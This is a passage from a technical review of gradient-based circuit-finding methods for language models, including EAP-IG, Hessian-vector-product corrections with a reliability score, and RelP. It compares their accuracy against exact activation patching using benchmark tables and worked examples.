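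$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk$$

A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3, the fully corrupted model has −3, and a circuit that leaves out inhibitory edges has 4.2. The circuit's faithfulness is then 7.2/6 = 1.2. The 0.2 above 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on the benchmark's private test prompts. In the table, "inputs" means EAP-IG as described above, and "activations" means the version by Marks and colleagues, which moves one layer at a time.

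| Task and model | CMD: EAP | CMD: inputs | CMD: activations | CPR: EAP | CPR: inputs | CPR: activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 1.82 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 2B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 2.07 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
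| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 2B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 |
| Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

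EAP-IG on inputs has a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 rows. On CMD it is better in four, equal in four and worse in three. Averaging gradients therefore mostly helps find edges that raise the metric, and the evidence that it better reproduces the model's full behaviour is mixed.

The CPR and CMD scores in a table row can't come from the same circuits, because CPR can't exceed one plus CMD. For Gemma-2 on IOI, a CMD of 0.04 would limit CPR to 1.04, but the table lists 3.20. A CPR this high means the circuits favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does, which could happen if they leave out suppressors.

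*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects that CMD penalises methods that correctly identify inhibitory components. Those components have large absolute scores, so they are added early and lower the performance of small circuits. A method that missed them could have a better CMD at small sizes, but its larger circuits would overshoot the full model's performance if it never added them.

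Neither score measures how accurately a method estimates the effect of patching one edge. Exact edge patching, which has no approximation error, had a CMD of 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG on inputs. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges are corrupted together. If the second reason is right, joint gradients could have an advantage, because the interaction terms that make them less accurate for single components may help in choosing a whole circuit.

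### How stable the scores are

Edge scores also depend on which prompts the researcher uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in GPT-2 small by patching every edge exactly on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, it often exceeded the mean, so the gradient adds further variation. If the scores were normally distributed, these ratios would give an edge the opposite sign to its average on about 2% of prompts with exact patching and at least 16% with EAP.

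Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges that two circuits share by the number found in either. The index averaged 0.56, equivalent to two circuits of equal size sharing about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.79 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

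Changing the method altered the circuits more. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, the circuits from seven configurations were compared with a median circuit. The overlap was 0.18 for EAP-IG on inputs with its usual settings and 0.07 for the average of the clean and corrupted gradients. But these circuits contained between 3 and 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. Their low overlap is weak evidence that the methods find different mechanisms for the task, because none of the circuits does the task well. On subject-verb agreement, where the circuits had 16 to 25 edges, the overlaps were between 0.53 and 1, but the circuits' predictions were no more accurate.

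Circuits are unstable but not arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied analytic choices, including the metric, corruption and prompts, in one model on one task. The resulting circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

For inhibition, the most important instability is in the sign of the score. Arad and colleagues describe a benchmark entry by Nikankin and colleagues, who noticed that EAP-IG gives some edges positive scores on some samples and negative scores on others. They resampled the data and removed edges whose sign was inconsistent, and their circuits had some of the best CMD scores. This filter can't distinguish estimation errors from real changes in an edge's role, so it would also remove an edge that suppresses the answer on some prompts and supports it on others, even if every estimate were exact.

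## Second-order corrections and the reliability score

Integrated gradients needs gradients from several points because one gradient can't show how the slope changes along the path. The second derivative at the clean activation measures how fast the slope is changing there, so including it might improve the estimate without gradients from more points. Zhang and Wang base a correction on this idea and add a score meant to identify unreliable estimates.

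### The correction and the score

Write $\delta = a' - a$ for the change in a component's activation. The Taylor expansion gives the error of attribution patching as

$$E - \hat{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L\,\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}$$

The quadratic term is the error that would result if the slope changed at a constant rate. The remainder $\Phi$ covers changes in that rate, and $L$ bounds how fast the second derivatives change between $a$ and $a'$. Halving the patch size divides the quadratic term by 4 and the bound on the remainder by 8, so the quadratic term makes up most of the error for small enough patches.

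For an activation with 4,096 elements, $H$ has nearly 17 million entries. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives the quadratic term without writing out the matrix:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, compute the gradient $\nabla m(a)$ and keep the record of operations that produced it.
2. Multiply the gradient by $\delta$ and sum the products, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to $a$. The result is $H\delta$.
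4. Multiply $H\delta$ by $\delta$, sum the products, halve the total and add it to the first-order estimate.

$$\hat{E}_{\text{HVP}} = \hat{E} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

The procedure takes one forward and two backward passes. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat{E}|}$$

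Zhang and Wang flag components whose score exceeds a threshold, usually between 0.1 and 0.3. If the first-order estimate is zero, they treat the score as infinite.

For the invented component introduced at the start, $m(a) = 4 + a - a^2$ has a constant second derivative of −2, so the remainder is zero and the correction is exact in all four cases.

| Clean and corrupted activation | First-order estimate | Second-order term | Corrected estimate, equal to the exact effect | Score |
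|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0.5 → 2 | 0 | −2.25 | −2.25 | Infinite |
| 0 → 2 | +2 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 → 1 | +3 | −1 | +2 | 0.33 |

When the remainder is negligible, an estimate can have the wrong sign only if the score is above 1. The score is unsigned, so it doesn't distinguish an underestimate from an overestimate. A researcher looking for inhibition could keep the signed ratio of the second-order term to the estimate. A positive ratio indicates an underestimate, a ratio between −1 and 0 indicates an overestimate, and a ratio below −1 indicates that the estimate has the wrong sign.

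### Several smaller steps

A saturated head is a much harder case, because its slope and second derivative are both close to zero. In the two-token example, where the gap falls from 8 to −2, the attention weight has a slope of 0.000335 and a second derivative of −0.000335. The first-order estimate of the change in weight is −0.0034. The second-order term adds $\frac{1}{2}(-0.000335)(10)^2$, or −0.0168, for a total of −0.020, while the true change is −0.88. The score of 5 correctly flags the head, but the corrected estimate recovers only about 2% of the effect.

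The bound on the remainder is too loose to be useful here. The sigmoid's third derivative reaches 0.125 in magnitude, so the bound allows a remainder of up to 20.8 for a weight that can only lie between 0 and 1.

For large patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the second-order formula at the start of each one:

$$\hat{E}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla m(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

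Each of the $K$ steps needs its own gradient and HVP, so the method takes $2K$ backward passes. The error bound falls as $1/K^2$. In the two-token example, two steps give a change in weight of −0.74, three give −1.17, five give −0.95 and ten give −0.90. The next table shows the method's results for the four patches of that head and for the SwiGLU unit whose gate opens from −6 to 4.

| Patch | Exact effect | First-order estimate | Score | One HVP step | Five HVP steps |
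|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 8 → −2 | +2.64 | +0.01 | 5.0 | +0.06 | +2.85 |
| Gap −8 → 2 | −2.64 | −0.01 | 5.0 | −0.06 | −2.85 |
| Gap −2 → 8 | −2.64 | −3.15 | 3.8 | −15.1 | −2.76 |
| Gap 8 → 6 | +0.006 | +0.002 | 1.0 | +0.004 | +0.006 |
| Gate −6 → 4 | −3.94 | +0.12 | 4.0 | +0.61 | −3.99 |

A single step can make an estimate worse. In the third row, the slope rises at first and then falls, but the formula extrapolates the initial rise, turning a 19% overestimate into an estimate nearly six times too large. With the closed gate, the estimate already has the wrong sign, and a single step makes it five times larger. Using five steps fixes both estimates.

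The table also shows that a high score doesn't mean a large missed effect. For a single attention score, $\tilde{R} = \frac{1}{2}|1-2p|\,|\Delta g|$, where $p$ is the clean weight and $\Delta g$ is the change in the gap. In deep saturation the score is half that change, whether or not the patch takes the head out of the flat region. Raising the gap from 8 to 18 would also give a score of 5, though the weight would barely change.

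A low reliability score can also be misleading. In the three-token example, where the patch moves attention from a neutral token to one that lowers the metric, the estimate is +0.012, the exact effect is −0.95 and the reliability score is 0.36, just high enough to flag the head. If the patch raises the third token's attention score to 10 instead of 8, the exact effect grows to −1.00, but the reliability score falls to 0.09 because the curvature from the first token almost cancels the curvature from the third. A researcher using a threshold of 0.1 would then accept an estimate of about +0.01 for a patch that switches on strong inhibition.

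### What the correction costs

HVP's published compute requirements depend on whether it corrects components one at a time or all together. Zhang and Wang derive it for one component at a time, but they attribute its speed to correcting every component in the model with two backward passes. On Pythia-410M, they report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching.

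But the joint calculation doesn't give the same answer. If $\delta$ contains the changes in all components, the correction for component $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The sum at the end is the same interaction term that makes joint integrated gradients differ from the effect of a single component. In the earlier example with $m = -a + 3ab$, the first-order estimate of −1 for $a$ was exact. The one-component correction leaves it unchanged, but the joint correction adds 1.5, which makes an inhibitory component look supportive.

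Interactions between heads are large in real models. For Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues compared each head's own curvature with its combined curvature with other heads, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pairwise terms. At the median, the combined curvature was 5.8 times as large as the head's own when they included 32 heads and 77 times as large when they included all 1,152. A joint correction could therefore consist mostly of interactions, depending on how much they cancel out.

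Correcting one component at a time avoids this but takes longer than exact patching. Zhang and colleagues timed both methods on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Neurons per layer | Seconds per layer: IOI | Factual completion | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HVP step | 256 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.8 |
| Four HVP steps | 256 | 131.5 | 131.6 | 132.0 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 256 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
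| Exact patching | 14,336 | 125.2 | 53.4 | 69.2 |

One HVP step took 8 to 19 times as long per neuron as exact patching. Correcting 256 neurons with four steps took longer than patching the entire layer exactly. Some of the gap may come from the implementation. In a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took as long as about 15 exact tests, but the HVPs ran one at a time and the exact tests ran in batches of 16.

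Zhang and Wang argue that HVP is the only practical second-order correction for models with 8 billion parameters or more, since integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, integrated gradients with ten steps takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes, about a thirtieth of the compute if a backward pass takes as much as two forward passes. That would take around 20 GPU-hours per task, which is within the 2.4 to 28.7 hours they report for HVP. They must also have patched these heads exactly to measure the errors of their estimates.

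### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On IOI, the corrupted prompt swaps the names. On greater-than and factual completion, the corrupted prompt has a random third token, as in their neuron tests, and the metric is again the log probability of the correct token.

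The error is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects across heads. If some heads have effects near zero, estimating zero for all five would give an error of at most 100%, and usually much less, so an error of 60% is very large.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One HVP step | Five HVP steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
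|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Greater-than, Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
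| Greater-than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | Not run |
| Factual, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Factual, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |
| Factual, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | Not run |

The IOI results clearly support the method in four of the five models, where one step removes a third to three fifths of the error and five steps remove 60% to 84%. In Pythia-410M, one step more than doubles the error, as it does for the third patch in the constructed table. Zhang and Wang likewise attribute the Pythia-410M failure to patches that are too large for a single Taylor step.

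The table omits a greater-than result for Gemma-2-2B, where one step supposedly lowered the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. According to a note in the paper, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task needs as single tokens, which makes the result hard to interpret.

The correction works much better for typical heads than the table suggests. On factual prompts, the median relative error over all heads and prompts fell from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The heads with the largest effects, which researchers most want to find, therefore have far larger errors than the median.

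At ten backward passes each, five HVP steps and ten-step integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and HVP did slightly better on the other two. In theory, integrated gradients is more accurate for a smooth metric if it takes its gradients at midpoints. Its leading error is then $m'''\delta^3/24n^2$ for $n$ points, compared with $m'''\delta^3/6K^2$ for $K$ HVP steps. For the same number of backward passes ($n = 2K$), its leading error is a sixteenth of HVP's. In the two-token example, ten midpoints give −0.884 and five HVP steps give −0.950, while the true change is −0.880.

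### The errors that remain on factual prompts

Zhang and Wang treat integrated gradients along one head's own path as the upper limit on accuracy, because the method should converge to the exact effect. But it leaves errors of 32% to 64% on factual prompts, and they don't explain why.

Too few steps are unlikely to explain the error. Integrated gradients and five-step HVP use different formulas, but their errors differ by at most half a percentage point on each of the three factual tasks where both ran. If both were still far from converging, such close agreement would be a coincidence. On IOI in Pythia-410M, increasing integrated gradients from 10 to 35 steps raised its error from 17.3% to 18.5%. The two methods therefore seem to converge to a value that differs from the measured effect.

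This could happen if the estimates and the exact runs used different patches. For example, an exact run might replace a head's output at every position when the estimate covers only one, or the code might draw a new random token for each method. Redrawing tokens can't explain the error on IOI, where the corrupted prompt is fixed. Rounding could also contribute, because the researchers used mixed precision for everything except the gradients. If a random token barely changed the answer, the effects would span a small range and rounding errors would be large in comparison. These are only possibilities, but a simple, direct check would be to run integrated gradients with several hundred steps on one head with a large remaining error and compare the result with that head's exact effect.

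The later experiments on Gemma-2-9B neurons show a weaker version of the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in each layer. On factual completion, integrated gradients lowered the layer's total relative error from 1.828% to 1.757%, while exact tests of about as many neurons lowered it to 1.725%. Integrated gradients removed about 70% as much error as exact testing, compared with 88% on IOI and 97% on subject-verb agreement. Using eight points instead of four changed none of these errors. Rounding is a more likely explanation here than for the top five heads because the effects of single neurons are so small.

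Until someone explains the gap, the factual rows can't show how inaccurate attribution patching is. If the reference values measure a different patch, part of attribution patching's 52% error on Gemma-2-2B comes from that mismatch. Attribution patching and integrated gradients differ by 11 percentage points on that task, which may be closer to the error that comes from using a single gradient.

### How well the score finds bad estimates

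Zhang and Wang tested the reliability score on 3,600 estimates for heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad.

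These percentages imply that about 16% of all the estimates were bad. They also don't fit well with the AUC of 0.70. Flagging 40% of components and catching 89% of the bad ones should give an AUC of about 0.79, even if the score ordered components at random on each side of the threshold. An AUC of 0.70 would mean that the score ordered them worse than at random on at least one side. The score may therefore be a poor guide to which flagged components to test first.

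The score did much better outside the quarter of estimates with the smallest activation changes. In the other three quarters, its AUC was above 0.97 in every model tested. The AUC was also above 0.97 in the upper three quarters by exact effect, although making that split requires exact patching. Most of the mistakes must therefore involve small patches or small effects, where a large relative error usually matters less.

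Zhang and Wang recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with a reported 28% of the compute. But the score already contains the second-order term, so once it is computed, correcting the estimate takes one addition. Selecting components saves compute only if the next step takes more than that addition, such as several HVP steps or an exact test.

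A threshold of 0.3 also leaves most of the error uncorrected. In a separate analysis, it flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting those components lowered the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, while correcting every head in these models lowered it by 72% to 90%.

### Rankings, sparse features and circuits

More accurate estimates changed the overall rankings very little. The largest gain in Kendall's $\tau$, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was from 0.719 to 0.734. The improvement was clearer near the top of the list. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, five HVP steps raised recovery of the true top five heads from 70% to 83%. On IOI in the same model, one step recovered all of the true top 20, compared with 95% for attribution patching.

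Zhang and Wang also tested one HVP step on sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using about 2,500 features at each of two layers and 50 IOI prompts. The step reduced the mean absolute error by 82% at layer 5 and 86% at layer 9, but the plain estimates already had correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996 with the exact effects, so there was little to correct. A single feature is usually a small part of the residual stream, so patching it is a small change whose effect a gradient estimates well.

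For circuits, they used the public test prompts of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. A higher CPR and a lower CMD are better.

| Task and model | CPR: EAP | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: five HVP steps | CMD: EAP | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: five HVP steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
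| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.027 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Easy science questions, Gemma-2-2B | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.017 |

Using five HVP steps gave the best results on both measures in five of the six rows. Zhang and Wang say they scored each edge in isolation. If so, their scores should resemble those from exact edge patching. But for Qwen on IOI, exact edge patching had a CMD of 0.49 in the benchmark's own results, compared with 0.018 for the HVP scores. The benchmark's exact patching may have used too few examples, or the HVP scores may include interactions between edges after all.

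The reported timings support the second reason. For 100 examples, five HVP steps on the 179,749 edges of the Qwen model took 8.8 seconds, far too little time for a separate calculation on each edge. The timings may come from a joint version and the scores from an isolated one, in which case the benchmark results support the isolated method but don't measure its speed.

### Where the error comes from

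Zhang and Wang count both the QK fix and GIM among the local corrections that can't remove errors from later layers. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass back through the network.

Their main evidence that these errors dominate is that the metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times larger than that of a neuron's activation function across three models. Like the near-zero correlation between the two derivatives, this ratio leaves out the gradient at the neuron's output, so it doesn't measure how much of the curvature is local.

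They also argue that most of the path after a neuron is linear, so the metric has little of the activation function's curvature. The chain rule implies the opposite, because if everything after the neuron were linear, all of the curvature would come from the neuron's activation function. Errors are also much smaller when neurons are patched after the activation, which suggests that the errors from patching before it have a mainly local cause.

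Their conclusion does hold for attention heads, almost by definition. A head's output passes through a linear map into the residual stream, with no nonlinearity directly after it, so any error must come from later layers. This doesn't conflict with the results of Kramár and colleagues, whose false negatives were mostly at queries and keys, right before a softmax.

The constructed examples show why neither correction replaces the other. With one saturated head, everything after the softmax is linear, so the QK fix gives the exact effect of +2.64, while one HVP step gives +0.06. With two saturated heads in a row, the exact effect is +2.07. The QK fix gives +0.009 and five HVP steps give +2.23.

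In an appendix, Zhang and Wang test AtP\*, which they implemented from the published description. On Pythia-410M, the errors for attention heads were 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for their AtP\* and 1.0% for one HVP step. For neurons before the activation, the errors were 35.2% for attribution patching, 33.8% for their AtP\* and 11.7% for HVP.

Their account of AtP\* differs from the original in several ways:

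| Part of AtP\* | Kramár and colleagues | Zhang and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| QK fix | Recomputes the softmax exactly for a patched query or key | Linearises the backward pass through the softmax |
| GradDrop | Removes the gradient through one whole layer at a time and averages the absolute results | Suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes |
| Cost of the combined method | Extra backward passes for every layer | The same as attribution patching |

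The original QK fix would not have changed the estimates for head outputs in this test. GradDrop could have changed them, but its positive ranking scores are unlikely to match signed effects closely. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about AtP\* as Kramár and colleagues designed it.

In the later neuron experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GradDrop to choose which neurons to test exactly. This hardly changed the total relative error, which went from 1.292% to 1.286% on IOI, for example. An error summed over 14,336 neurons can't show whether GradDrop found a few important ones that the plain ranking missed. A fairer comparison would patch queries and keys exactly, apply the original QK fix and multi-step HVP to the same nodes, and report the sign and size of each error.

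## Replacing the derivative: RelP and GIM

Integrated gradients and the second-order corrections improve an estimate by computing more derivatives. RelP and GIM instead keep the single backward pass of attribution patching and replace some of the derivatives in it. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the incoming gradient by the slope of each operation. At operations such as a softmax, a normalisation layer or a gated product, RelP and GIM replace that slope with a number that should describe a large change better.

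The number that replaces the derivative depends only on the clean run, so the estimate still grows in proportion to the patch. A proportional estimate can't be accurate both for a patch that opens a closed gate and for a smaller one that leaves it closed.

### The rules in RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, take their rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining a network's output. LRP starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each component's share of the score among its inputs. Its rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Dividing a component's share by its activation gives a coefficient $\rho$, which RelP uses in place of the gradient:

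$$\hat{E}_{\text{RelP}} = (a'-a)^{\top}\rho$$

| Operation | Forward pass | Backward rule |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Subtracts the mean and divides by a scale | Treat the scale as a constant |
| Activation function | $\text{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$ or $\text{GELU}(g) = g\,\Phi(g)$ | Treat $\sigma(g)$ or $\Phi(g)$ as a constant and use it as the slope |
| Gated product | $h = S\,u$, where $S$ is the gate's output | Halve both derivatives, giving $u/2$ for $S$ and $S/2$ for $u$ |
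| Attention | $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$ | Treat the weights $A_{ij}$ as constants |
| Linear layer | $y = Wx$ | Keep the ordinary derivative |

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In their experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the product rule only in the gated models (Qwen2 and Gemma 2) and did not use the attention rule. They used the other three rules in every model.

For SiLU, the activation rule gives a slope of $\text{SiLU}(g)/g$. This is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the clean point on the curve, so the rule is exact if the patch sets $g$ to zero. Combined with the product rule, it is exact if the patch sets both $g$ and $u$ to zero:

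$$-g\cdot\frac{u}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{SiLU}(g)}{g} \;-\; u\cdot\frac{\text{SiLU}(g)}{2} = -\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

Ordinary gradients would give about twice this value for a wide-open gate because they assign the whole output to each signal. But a corrupted prompt rarely sets both signals to zero, and the rules' guarantee doesn't cover other replacement values.

The LayerNorm rule has a similar limit because it ignores changes in the residual stream's length. Suppose the stream has two elements, the model divides it by its length, and the metric is the first normalized element minus the second. Changing the stream from (5, 0) to (0, 5) lowers the metric from 1 to −1. The rule correctly estimates a change of −2 because the length stays the same, while the ordinary gradient gives −1. If the patch instead halves the stream from (5, 0) to (2.5, 0), the metric doesn't change. The ordinary gradient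 correctly gives 0, but the rule gives −0.5.

### RelP on a closed gate

In the SwiGLU example, a patch opens the gate of an inhibitory unit from −6 to 4 while $u$ stays at 2. The activation rule replaces the slope of −0.0123 with $\sigma(-6)$, or +0.0025. The estimated change in output is half of 2 × 0.0025 × 10, or 0.025, and the estimated effect on the metric is −0.012. The estimate now has the correct sign, but the exact effect is −3.94, about 320 times larger.

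| Clean $g$, $u$ | Patched $g$, $u$ | Exact effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6, 2 | 4, 2 | −3.94 | +0.12 | −0.012 |
| −2, 2 | 4, 2 | −4.17 | +0.54 | −0.36 |
| −6, 0 | 4, 2 | −3.93 | +0.015 | +0.007 |
| 1, 1 | 3, 3 | −3.92 | −1.66 | −0.73 |
| 4, 2 | −6, 2 | +3.94 | +10.53 | +4.91 |

In the first row, RelP replaces a sign flip with a false negative. Its estimate is only a tenth as large as the one from attribution patching, so the unit is harder to find in a ranking by absolute value. In the third row, RelP's estimate still has the wrong sign, because $u$ starts at zero and the only remaining term comes from the gate's clean output, which is slightly negative.

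RelP helps most in the last row, where the patch closes an open gate and the estimate is 25% too large instead of 2.7 times too large. The rules therefore work better when a patch removes inhibition that is active on the clean prompt than when it switches inhibition on.

They can also help with cancellation. In the earlier example of an inhibitory head that a later unit mostly offsets, the exact total was +0.20 and attribution patching estimated −0.02. If the later MLP has no second signal $u$, the activation rule gives exactly +0.20, because the patch sets the unit's gate signal to zero. In a gated MLP, the product rule also halves the compensation, although only $g$ has changed. The estimate is then +0.60, which has the right sign but is three times too large.

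### Attention weights as constants

The attention rule would make the problem with queries and keys worse. It holds the attention weights constant, and queries and keys act only through those weights, so their estimates would all be exactly zero, whether or not the head is saturated.

The rule also removes part of the estimate for earlier components. A head's estimate omits any effect it has by changing a later head's query, which is largely how the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit act. An inhibitory head that acted only this way would disappear from the ranking.

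Because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left this rule out, their version of RelP keeps the ordinary softmax derivative. In the example where patching a key lowers the attention gap from 8 to −2, RelP still estimates the effect as +0.01, when the exact effect is +2.64. A researcher could combine RelP with the QK fix by using RelP's coefficient for each attention weight in place of the gradient, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't test this.

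### How closely RelP matches exact patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. The corrupted prompt swapped the two names, and the metric was the logit difference. The nodes were the residual stream and the outputs of whole attention and MLP layers. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each method's estimates and the exact effects.

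| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | MLP outputs: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | Attention outputs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
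| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP's estimates had a higher correlation with the exact effects than those of plain attribution patching (AtP) in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and the gain was largest for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 large, AtP's estimates for MLP layers were essentially uncorrelated with the exact effects, while RelP's correlation was 0.96.

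In GPT-2 small, RelP clearly improved the estimates for the first MLP layer, where Nanda had already found attribution patching unreliable. The results were much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where RelP's correlations were between 0.55 and 0.62.

RelP's improvement for MLP outputs must come from its rules in later layers, because the patched node comes after the gates in its own layer. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that RelP corrects closed gates in the patched layer. The experiment applied the rules together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small in the earlier experiment didn't make attribution patching on the residual stream more accurate, so the activation rule may account for much of the gain.

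Estimates can also have large errors despite a high correlation with the correct values. The correlation doesn't change if every estimate is half the correct size, and a few large effects can dominate it. Suppose one node has an effect of +10, ten have +0.3 and ten have −0.3. A method that estimates the large effect correctly but reverses the sign of all twenty small ones still has a correlation of 0.96. The results therefore support using RelP to find the layers with the largest effects, but don't show how often it correctly identifies a weaker inhibitory component.

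Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found by integrated gradients with ten steps, which takes far more compute. RelP's neuron circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients.

### How GIM changes the backward pass

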